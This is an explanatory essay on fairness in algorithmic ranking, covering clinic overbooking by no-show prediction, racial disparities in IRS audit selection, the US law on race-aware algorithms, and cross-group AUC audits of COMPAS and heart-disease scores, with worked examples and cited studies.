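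The cheapest schedule gives the A patients 9:00 and 9:30 to themselves and books both B patients at 10:00. Both B patients come on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of days. One of them then waits half an hour, and the doctor finishes half an hour late. A B patient who has come finds the other one there 60% of the time, and has an even chance of going second, so the expected wait is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac12 \times 30 = 9 \text{ minutes.}$$

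The A patients never wait. Expected waiting, overtime and idle time are 10.8 minutes each, for a total cost of 97. If the clinic instead booked the two A patients together at 10:00, both would show up on 81% of days and the total cost would be 219.

In a longer session, the delay also spreads to the next patient. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-patient session in which the clinic books two unreliable patients together and a third right after them. If the first two both come, the third also has to wait.

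The predictions in the four-patient example are exactly right, so a calibration audit would find nothing wrong, as with the twenty cases. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes such an audit at Mount Sinai in New York. The audit used 2.9 million records from a live model to compare predicted and actual no-show rates within subgroups of patients. Audits like this are worth doing, but they can't detect the nine-minute gap, because it comes from how the clinic uses correct probabilities.

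Perfect predictions would remove most of the problem, since the clinic could plan around the actual absentees, but existing models are far from perfect. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) lists one deployed at a large US health system with an AUC of 0.646 on days with normal weather. Such a model can identify a group of patients who are less likely to attend on average, but often can't predict which of them will come on a given day.

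### The gap at a specialty clinic

Samorani, Harris and colleagues measured the effect in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2021), using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at the clinic, on the US East Coast (Jercich, *Study*, Healthcare IT News). About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023). Under standard scheduling, with individual predictions and the cost C, Black patients waited about 30% longer than non-Black patients.

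Other clinics have similar differences in attendance. In *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics*, a review of about 71,000 appointments, the odds of a no-show were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. At that ratio, if 15% of white patients missed an appointment, about 21% of Black patients would. Shanklin and colleagues trace the difference to income and its consequences, and Healthcare Brew mentions time off work, transport and childcare.

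The 30% gap is in time spent in the waiting room on the day of the visit. It doesn't cover the weeks a patient may wait for an appointment, which Samorani said in Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* he would study in further research. The gap is also a ratio, so it adds only three minutes to a ten-minute wait. However, the harm may grow over time. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier version of the study, warns that long waits may discourage patients and lead to more no-shows. The model would then learn from absences that the schedule helped cause.

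### Disparity as a term in the objective

Samorani and colleagues left the predictor alone and changed the cost that the second program minimises. Their "race-aware" objective counts the waiting time of whichever racial group expects to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. One way to write this uses m for the expected number of patients who come and w for the average wait of those who do, with a subscript for the group:

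$$C' = \omega\,(m_A + m_B)\max(w_A, w_B) + \tau O + \gamma I.$$

The program charges the clinic as though everyone waited as long as the worse-off group. When group B waits longer, this equals the ordinary cost plus a penalty for the gap:

$$C' = C + \omega\, m_A\,(w_B - w_A).$$

If the groups wait equally long, the penalty disappears and the two objectives agree.

In the four-patient example, 1.8 A patients and 1.2 B patients come on average. Moving the double-booked slot to an earlier time gives these results, with waits in minutes:

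| Time of the B patients' shared slot | A's average wait | B's average wait | Ordinary cost C | Race-aware cost C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 9.0 | 97.2 | 113.4 |
| 9:30 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 98.3 | 104.8 |
| 9:00 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 99.3 | 100.8 |

The ordinary objective is lowest at 10:00 and the race-aware objective is lowest at 9:00. Choosing 9:00 raises the ordinary objective's value by only 2%. Patients wait longer in total, but the doctor's expected overtime and idle time each fall from 10.8 to 8.7 minutes. If both B patients come at 9:00, the session runs late from the start, and the doctor can use any later absence to catch up.

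How much equal waiting raises the clinic's weighted total depends on the weights. If the clinic counted a minute of overtime as 2 and a minute of idle time as 1, equal waiting would raise the total by 28%. With the example's original weights, the increase is small because the clinic values the doctor's time far above the patients'.

### Changing the predictor instead

Shanklin and colleagues present the 2021 study's results for four remedies, including how much each lowers schedule quality compared with standard scheduling.

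| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scheduling | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | 0% | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not statistically significant | 1% |

Without individual predictions, the clinic treats every patient as having the average no-show risk. This closes the racial gap but discards all the model's information about individual patients, including information that has little to do with race.

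Removing the socio-economic features (a patient's zip code, marital status and employment) leaves a gap of 10%, because the model still uses past no-shows, which reflect the same difficulties with work and transport. Deleting the inspector features in Chicago failed for a similar reason. Removing the socio-economic features also makes the predictions worse, so the clinic pays 4% more.

The race-unaware objective minimises the waits of the individual patients with the longest expected waits, whatever their race. It helps Black patients to the extent that they are over-represented among them. At this clinic, it left a larger racial gap than the race-aware objective and cost more.

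Shanklin and colleagues also suggest quotas for the desirable slots. If 30% of patients are Black, for example, the program could consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of those slots and other patients at least 60%. These quotas would allow a good deal of inequality, since they guarantee Black patients only two-thirds of their proportional share and other patients six-sevenths of theirs.

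### The case for leaving the prediction alone

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a clinic should consider the predictor and the scheduling program separately when deciding which to correct. If the predictions are poor, it should correct the predictor first. If they are accurate, it should keep them and change the program's objective, because hiding true information from the program makes the schedule worse for both patients and doctors. Even an accurate forecast that a patient may not come doesn't settle who should wait, because that also depends on what the clinic chooses to minimise.

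Their moral argument applies a framework by Luciano Floridi and colleagues with five principles for the ethics of AI. They argue that standard scheduling violates three of these principles. In their view, it harms Black patients by reducing their access to care, fails to promote their well-being, and is unjust because it continues a long history of unequal treatment. Samorani and colleagues started from a similar premise, calling it "fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted show rate, in a passage that Jercich quotes.

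An obvious objection is that the remedy sorts patients by race to achieve racial fairness. Shanklin and colleagues dismiss this worry as "squeamishness" and reply that ignoring race helps to preserve existing inequalities. Their results are a better answer, because the race-unaware objective had both a larger gap and a higher cost. Refusing to use race at this clinic would therefore have made service worse on average. Whether this holds elsewhere depends on how closely race and attendance are linked.

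The law on using race in scheduling is not fully settled. US rules restrict the use of race in lending, housing and hiring, but Samorani told Healthcare Brew in 2023 that healthcare was "quite unregulated" by comparison. Shanklin and colleagues cite 2019 guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration that discourage the use of race in critical tasks such as diagnosis. They think scheduling probably isn't a critical task, but still advise checking the law separately for each use and jurisdiction.

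Patients who now wait longer could also object. In the four-patient example, B's average wait is nine minutes under all three schedules, and the groups become nearly equal only because A's wait rises from zero to ten. Philosophers call this levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone in the worse-off group better off. In a longer session, the program has more ways to shorten B's wait, but some reliable patients will usually have to give up good slots. Santa Clara Magazine acknowledges that white patients "would have to share in the wait". In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, called the method a "rare win-win-win situation", which is hard to reconcile with some patients waiting longer. A sounder defence is that reliable patients had short waits partly because the people in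 double-booked slots had long ones.

The argument that patients shouldn't suffer for missing appointments because they lack a car or can't leave work applies equally to a poor white patient, but the race-aware objective uses only group averages and may leave that patient in the worst slot. Harris, interviewed for Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, suggests that clinics also check waits by other demographic or socio-economic factors and balance any that differ, though this works only for groups that the clinic thinks to check.

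Schedulers can limit each person's wait without dividing patients into groups. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) presents a method that guarantees every customer a maximum wait, fixed in advance, and keeps costs down by accounting for no-shows when choosing the order. The guarantee protects poor white patients as well as Black patients. One group could still wait longer on average than another within the limit.

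Leaving the prediction alone also assumes that the prediction is good. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested a model based on health records in primary care and found that it overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones. Overbooking based on such scores would produce more collisions than planned. If the B patients in the example actually came 70% of the time, both would turn up on 49% of days instead of 36%. Following Shanklin and colleagues' reasoning, a clinic with this model should fix the model first.

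Clinics approached the researchers about replacing their old algorithms, according to Santa Clara Magazine, but none seems to have published results from real appointments. The 1% figure is therefore based on computed schedules and one clinic's data.

### Using the score to offer help

A clinic can also use the score to decide whom to help, so that a high rank becomes an advantage rather than a burden. Flagel describes an academic health system whose staff rejected overbooking on equity grounds. The no-show model came with the health system's records software and used ethnicity, religion and financial class among its inputs. The staff tried targeted outreach instead, and no-show rates at 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% relative to the year before. There was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

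Firmer evidence comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, where staff phoned patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%. TechTarget reports that callers offered telehealth or transport to patients who said they would struggle to get there. The no-show rate was 33% with the calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients it was 36% with the calls and 42% without, so the calls helped most where attendance was lowest. TechTarget describes the Black patients' rate as "36 percent lower", but 36% was the rate itself, and the relative reduction was about 14%. The clinic kept the model. Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers led the study, says the extra contact was valuable because access to technology is unequal across Cleveland.

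Automated calls cost less and also reduced no-shows. The University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* reports a 2024 trial with 59,994 high-risk patients, in which adding a call to the usual texts cut no-shows from 11.3% to 9.6%. The effect was largest in the quarter of patients with the highest risk.

Flagel also cites a review of interventions guided by no-show models. In three trials of targeted phone calls, the median no-show rate was 39% lower than in the comparison groups. A trial of targeted texts across 158,669 appointments found a 9% reduction. The review's evidence on the effect of overbooking was of very low certainty, though its main measure was attendance, which overbooking isn't meant to improve. No study has compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone, so the score's contribution is still unknown.

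Some causes of no-shows lie with the clinic. In *Nudging New York*, a study of 53,149 visits to clinics for disadvantaged patients, a reminder had little effect on no-show rates. The strongest predictors were whether the patient was assigned to a provider with a regular panel of patients and how far ahead the appointment was booked. A clinic that sees only a high score may double-book the slot of a patient who mainly needed an earlier date.

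Clinics also have to rank patients for outreach calls, because staff can phone only so many people. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, found about 60% of no-shows among the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk, so a short call list could reach most of the likely absentees. They recommend safeguards to ensure that predictions bring patients more support and don't restrict their access. Unlike in overbooking, the patient who loses out from a wrong score is the one whose risk the model underestimates, because that patient gets no call. The external validation study warns that, depending on the cut-off, a clinic could miss chances to help patients from some racial and ethnic groups.

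## Tax audits: ranking by the chance of an error or by its size

A tax audit burdens the people at the front of the queue, as overbooking does. The taxpayer has to find documents and explain them, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often holds back the refund until the audit is finished. The IRS audits few returns (about one in 200 individual returns in 2014), so the order decides whether it examines a return at all. A classifier ranks returns by the chance that they contain an error, while a regression, which predicts an amount, ranks them by how much tax is likely to be missing.

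### Two returns and one audit

Suppose the IRS can afford one audit and has two returns to choose from.

| | Chance of an error | Missing tax if there is one | Expected missing tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker claiming a credit for a child | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Owner of a cash business | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The classifier puts the worker first and the regression puts the owner first. Write δ for the missing tax and x for everything the IRS can see on the return. If no one overstates their tax, the regression estimates

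$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x] = P(\delta > 0 \mid x)\times \mathbb{E}[\delta \mid \delta > 0,\, x].$$

The classifier estimates only the first factor, the chance of an error. Both models can be perfectly calibrated and still select different taxpayers for audit, and making the classifier more accurate won't make its score reflect the $50,000.

Auditing the owner brings in eleven times as much on average. But four times out of five the owner will owe nothing more, compared with one time in ten for the worker. The share of audits that find no substantial error is called the no-change rate, and the IRS tries to keep it low.

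### What random audits reveal

Ordinary audit records can't show which ranking is better, because the IRS learns about errors only on the returns it chose to examine. But it also audits a random sample of returns, almost line by line, for research. Black, Elzayn and colleagues used about 71,900 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Vertical equity is the principle that a tax system should treat people with different incomes differently, in appropriate ways.

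In the random audits, the share of returns with at least $200 of missing tax rose with income, and the average error was largest in the top tenth of incomes. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth.

To see whether better models would help, Black and colleagues trained several on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. They sorted the returns by each model's output and took the top 0.644%, the average audit rate of those years. The classifiers predicted whether at least $200 was missing. The simplest, linear discriminant analysis, resembles the method the IRS has historically used. A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the earlier ones. The researchers also calculated what a perfect ranking by the true amounts would achieve.

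| Ranking | Revenue ($ billion a year) | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 29.40 | 0% |
| Linear discriminant classifier | 6.07 | 12.8% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 4.05 | 4.2% |
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% |
| The same, with demographic parity | 2.75 | 8.0% |
| The same, with equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% |
| The same, with equalised odds | 0.53 | 13.6% |
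| The same, with audit rates that can't fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% |
| Random forest regression | 10.22 | 23.3% |
| Gradient-boosted regression | 10.20 | 20.0% |

The random forest classifier was very good at finding returns with errors, and only 3.5% of the audits it selected found nothing. But those audits raised half as much money as the older method's, and it selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on richer people's returns are harder to predict. If so, few of those returns would score close to 1, and the cutoff was so strict that only returns with such scores were selected. Bachmat and Livni Navon's simulation showed the same effect.

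### Why constraints on the classifier fell short

The next step was to apply the usual fairness constraints, treating each tenth of the income distribution as a group. Requiring equal true positive rates or equalised odds moved some audits away from low- and middle-income taxpayers, but taxpayers with the highest incomes were still under-audited and revenue fell by more than three quarters. Part of the fall may be because the constrained models had to be trained on a resampled version of the data.

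The fairness constraints didn't hold in the final list of audits. Training applied them to the classifier's predictions for the whole population, but the IRS would audit only the top 0.644%. With the model trained for demographic parity, for example, audit rates differed across income deciles.

Black and colleagues then put a constraint on the list itself. A linear program chose the audits with the highest total probability of an error, provided that no income tenth had a lower audit rate than a poorer one. This worked and cost only $50 million. But the program did no more than the condition required, giving every tenth from the fourth upwards the same audit rate, and revenue stayed at $3 billion.

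A constraint of this kind changes how many audits each income group gets, but not which returns the IRS picks within a group. If the agency in the two-return example had to audit one business owner, and used the classifier's scores to choose, it would pick the owner most certain to have made some mistake, perhaps $300 of forgotten interest, over the one who might be hiding $50,000.

When the models predicted the size of an error instead of the chance of one, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income, close to the pattern of the perfect ranking, and revenue more than tripled. About 23% of the random forest regression's audits matched those of the perfect ranking, compared with almost none of the classifier's. But the no-change rate was also higher. Of roughly 1.1 million people audited, about 260,000 would have nothing to correct under the random forest regression, compared with about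 40,000 under the classifier. Ranking by the $200 label aims only to avoid these audits, which seems hard to defend for a tax authority, but regression gives no separate weight to avoiding them.

### The cost of an audit

These comparisons hold the number of audits fixed, but an agency's budget is in dollars. The IRS checks many low-income returns by letter and sends examiners to see richer taxpayers. The researchers estimate that an audit in the top tenth by income can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

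In the example, suppose a letter to the worker costs $25 and a visit to the owner costs $400. Auditing the worker would then bring in an expected $36 per dollar spent and auditing the owner $25, so the worker ranks first again. For the price of one visit, the IRS could write to sixteen such workers and expect $14,400, compared with $10,000 from the owner.

The real data showed the same pattern. The regression's audits would have cost about $500 million, four times the estimated actual budget of $125 million. When Black and colleagues limited spending to $125 million and audited returns in order of predicted amount until the money ran out, the regression raised $2.2 billion and the random forest classifier raised $3.7 billion. Ranking by predicted amount per dollar of cost raised $21.1 billion, because the money paid for far more audits, but nearly all of them were of people with low incomes.

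Audits by letter cost the IRS little, partly because it treats a failure to reply as an admission of error. Many concern the earned income tax credit (EITC), which pays low- and middle-income workers, with more for those with children. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of taxpayers in EITC letter audits were found noncompliant because they didn't reply, didn't reply fully or never received the letter. Recorded errors are therefore a doubtful measure of real errors, much like citations in Chicago.

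### Estimating a racial gap without racial data

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so for years nobody could say whether it audited racial groups at equal rates. In 2021 an executive order required federal agencies to assess the racial effects of their programmes, and Treasury economists began working with a Stanford team, according to the university's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2023). Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), analysed 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014.

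They estimated the probability b that each taxpayer is Black from first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G, using Bayes' rule:

$$b = \frac{P(F\mid B)\,P(S\mid B)\,P(G\mid B)\,P(B)}{\sum_{r} P(F\mid r)\,P(S\mid r)\,P(G\mid r)\,P(r)},$$

where B means Black and r runs over Black and non-Black. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each race, which is surely false. To check the results, the Treasury matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people state their own race. The estimates were reasonably well calibrated.

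Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the audit gap in two ways. One counts a taxpayer with b = 0.7 as seven tenths of a Black taxpayer and three tenths of a non-Black one. With Y = 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the gap is

$$D_p = \frac{\sum_i b_iY_i}{\sum_i b_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)Y_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}.$$

The first method's estimate is too low if, among people with the same b, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 1 and b = 0. Its estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher b more. Both conditions held in North Carolina, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

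The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Results were similar in four other years between 2010 and 2018. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explains about a fifth of the gap. About 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, which were, by the lower estimate, 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. Computers make nearly all of these selections without using race as an input.

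### Which missing dollars to look for

Black claimants owed more on average, but the IRS audited them at a higher rate even among people with similar amounts of missing tax. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked at what the agency was searching for. Its main selection system for the EITC, the Dependent Database, is built to identify people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, rather than missing tax in general.

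Using the random audits, they simulated other ways to choose the same share of claimants, 1.45%.

| Rule for choosing EITC returns | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Average missing tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaim | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaim | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total missing tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
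| True total missing tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Predicting overclaimed credits almost reproduced the real gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants, while predicting all missing tax reversed the gap and found 70% more per audit. The two targets select different people. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of others, and these mistakes lead to large overclaims. The people who owe the most in total are business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which is meant for low earners. These owners are disproportionately non-Black. A rule that counts only credits misses most of what they owe, because the largest possible EITC in 2014 was $6,143.

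All four simulated rules rank by dollars. Elzayn and colleagues also tried ranking by the probability of an overclaim and found no sign that the choice between probability and dollars drove the racial gap. In the earlier study, ranking by amount instead of probability shifted audits between income groups, but here the racial gap depended on which dollars the model counted.

None of the rules gives equal audit rates, so all fail demographic parity. Prediction error also adds to the gap in either direction. Ranking by predicted instead of true overclaims raises the audit rate for Black taxpayers from 2.31% to 2.84%. One likely reason is that the IRS checks children's parentage against birth records, and the father is missing from those records more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

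Searching for all missing tax would raise the share of EITC audits that go to returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns cost the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for any other EITC return, so total examination costs would rise almost tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but in the short run the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people.

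Elzayn and colleagues relate their finding to a case in health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs, as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking how well the scores predicted cost would have missed the problem. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. A 2024 federal rule required health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts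 to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use in patient care. Methods that give each group places in proportion to its merit have the same difficulty, because someone has to choose what counts as merit.

### What the IRS changed

In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged that the agency may be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. In a letter to the Senate, quoted in L.A. Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers*, he said the agency was considering a target broader than EITC overclaims.

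The most visible change was a drop in audits. In fiscal year 2024, the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, and moved staff to other work. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reports these figures in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Fewer audits narrow the gap in percentage points but don't necessarily make selection more even. If the IRS had cut everyone's 2014 audit rate by 53%, the rates among claimants would have been 1.41% and 0.49%, still almost three to one.

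The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to assess eligibility for credits. The other, which began in August 2024, audits the business expenses of EITC claimants by letter to test whether the IRS can pursue the broader target at low cost. The agency expected early results in June 2025, but none seem to be public. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

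The no-change rate, which the IRS uses to judge its audits, counts people who don't answer the audit letter as confirmed errors, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to answer. Because past results shape the next year's plan, the IRS could keep auditing people who don't reply and mistake this for accuracy. GAO lists all six of its recommendations as open, and the IRS's updates stop in January 2025, the month President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Stanford study.

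Since then the IRS has lost much of the staff that a broader target would need. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, and that the agency started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal 2025. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). Taxgirl (2026), a tax commentator, points out that the extra tax proposed after field audits has fallen since 2023, while the amount proposed after letter audits rose in 2025.

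The IRS is also under pressure to go back to auditing credits. The improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). With fewer examiners and more overclaims, the obvious choice is to send cheap letters asking about the children people claim. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the racial gap in audits for the years since the IRS changed how it selects returns.

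### What US law allows

An agency may change the prediction target and may also group cases by income, as Black and colleagues did. US courts require only that an economic classification have a rational basis, and Chicago could sort restaurants by inspector or region under the same lenient test.

Race is very different because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires government decisions that depend on someone's race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few policies meet that standard. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions, partly because admissions are zero-sum, so preferring some applicants disadvantages others. The same is true of a queue with limited capacity. An IRS rule that lowered the scores of taxpayers who are probably Black would almost certainly fail, unless perhaps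 it remedied specific, proven discrimination by the agency. The race-aware schedule of Samorani and colleagues would be very hard to defend at a public clinic, and private clinics that take federal money face the same standard under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

The test is somewhat easier to meet for sex, but a statistical difference alone isn't enough. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court rejected different drinking ages for men and women, although the state showed that young men were arrested for drunk driving far more often than young women. This precedent is awkward for the IRS, because GAO found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database date from 2001 and vary by sex.

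The law does much less about unequal results. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral rule with a racially uneven effect has violated the Constitution only if the government intended that effect. Regulations under Title VI also covered unintended effects, but only for recipients of federal money. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop relying on such rules as far as possible, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own. A 1998 law does require the IRS to evaluate its employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly and equitably, and TIGTA considers racial disparities in audit selection incompatible with that standard.

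The case that matters most for model builders falls between these positions, where race shapes the design of a ranking but no individual's score depends on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a city broke the law by throwing out a promotion exam after seeing the racial pattern of the results, but said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all before giving it. By analogy, choosing a broader audit target in advance is much safer than reordering a finished list. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that removing bias from a model in this way isn't a racial preference at all. The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance is stricter and warns recipients of federal money against neutral criteria chosen as stand-ins for race.

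Supporters of using group membership can point out that the IRS's audits were racially uneven even though it ignored race, and that nobody could measure the gap until researchers estimated taxpayers' race. Opponents reply that two people with identical returns shouldn't face different odds of an audit because of a surname and an address, especially when the guess about their race may be wrong. That is a strong objection to adjusting scores but a weak one to measuring results, which changes nobody's place in the queue. The tax studies also show that an agency can sometimes close a racial gap without using race in the ranking, since changing the target more than closed the gap in audits. The specialty clinic had no equally good substitute for using race.

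## Auditing the order: recidivism and heart disease scores

The Stanford team measured whom the IRS had audited. An auditor can also test a classifier's scores before anyone acts on them. To do this, the auditor checks how often a case that turned out positive ranks above one that turned out negative, and whether that rate depends on the groups the two cases belong to. Kallus and Zhou based a measure on this comparison and tried it on scores for reoffending and heart disease.

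### Pairs within and across groups

Write R₁ for the score of a random positive and R₀ for that of a random negative. If there are no ties, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = P(R_1 > R_0).$$

Kallus and Zhou take the positive from one group and the negative from another. Their cross-group AUC is

$$\text{xAUC}(a,b) = P(R_1^{a} > R_0^{b}),$$

the chance that a positive of group a outranks a negative of group b. A random order gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The unfairness they look for is a difference between xAUC(a,b) and xAUC(b,a).

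Suppose an agency handles six cases, one a day, in this order:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| Positive? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Four positives and two negatives make eight pairs.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs in the right order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 of 2 | AUC of A = 1.0 |
| B | B | 2 of 2 | AUC of B = 1.0 |
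| A | B | 2 of 2 | xAUC(A,B) = 1.0 |
| B | A | 1 of 2 | xAUC(B,A) = 0.5 |

Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the overall AUC is 0.875. This is the plain average of the four values because each row has a quarter of the pairs. In general, each value counts in proportion to its number of pairs:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{a,b} P(a \mid Y=1)\,P(b \mid Y=0)\;\text{xAUC}(a,b),$$

where xAUC(a,a) is the ordinary AUC within group a. An auditor who calculated only the within-group values would find two perfect scores and miss that a negative from A goes ahead of a positive from B.

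In the twenty-case example, the within-group AUCs were 0.82 for A and 0.80 for B. The cross-group AUCs were 0.86 for A's positives and 0.78 for B's, so the difference grew from two points to eight.

The weights in the formula also make the overall AUC an unreliable way to choose between models. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove that one score can beat another within every group and still lose overall, because the overall AUC also counts pairs whose members come from different groups. They compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four kinds of task. In 66 of the comparisons, the method that won on every task lost under some mixture of the tasks. An agency's better model could likewise become the worse one by overall AUC when the mix of neighbourhoods or patients changes.

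### Reoffending and heart disease

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were calibrated and about equally accurate within each group, as measured by the AUC. Kallus and Zhou tested that defence with data on 6,167 defendants. They trained their own logistic regression on facts such as age and prior arrests instead of using the company's scores.

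A positive in the analysis is a defendant who did *not* reoffend within two years, and a negative is one who reoffended violently, so a high score is good for the defendant.

Their second dataset, from the Framingham heart study, has 4,658 people. There a positive is someone who developed coronary heart disease within ten years.

| Data and model | Groups a and b | AUC within a and b | xAUC(a,b) and xAUC(b,a) |
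|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Black, white | 0.737, 0.701 | 0.604, 0.813 |
| COMPAS, RankBoost | Black, white | 0.745, 0.703 | 0.599, 0.827 |
| Framingham, logistic regression | men, women | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.795, 0.737 |
| Framingham, RankBoost | men, women | 0.789, 0.797 | 0.822, 0.761 |

The COMPAS model had a slightly higher within-group AUC for Black defendants than for white defendants, but in comparisons across races it worked much worse for Black defendants who didn't reoffend. When a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as lower risk only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. The standard errors are about two points, so chance can't explain the 21-point gap. The gap appeared even though the scores were calibrated for both races.

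Kallus and Zhou also examined which defendants were misranked. They compared each race's reoffenders with everyone who hadn't reoffended, and each race's non-reoffenders with everyone who had. The racial gap was larger among reoffenders. A random non-reoffender outranked a Black reoffender 77% of the time but a white reoffender only 64% of the time. Much of the gap therefore came from white reoffenders whose scores were too favourable. Fifteen of them ranked above nearly all the Black defendants who hadn't reoffended.

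The Framingham model had the same AUC for men and women to three decimal places. But a man who developed heart disease outranked a healthy woman 79.5% of the time, while a woman who developed it outranked a healthy man 73.7% of the time. If a clinic called patients in for preventive care in score order, women who needed it would more often wait behind men who didn't. The gap is much smaller than for COMPAS, and standard errors of one to two points make it less certain.

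RankBoost learns directly to rank positives above negatives, without estimating probabilities first. It left the Framingham gap almost the same and widened the COMPAS gap to 23 points. This isn't surprising, since RankBoost is designed to reduce the number of misordered pairs, regardless of which group the positives belong to.

### A gap without any errors

The cross-group values can also differ when every score equals the true probability. Suppose each case scores either 0.8 or 0.2, with two thirds of group A and one third of group B scoring 0.8. The base rates are then 60% and 40%. The AUC is 0.78 within each group, but xAUC(A,B) is 0.89 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.67. Group A's negatives score high more often than group B's do, because they resemble A's many positives on the model's inputs.

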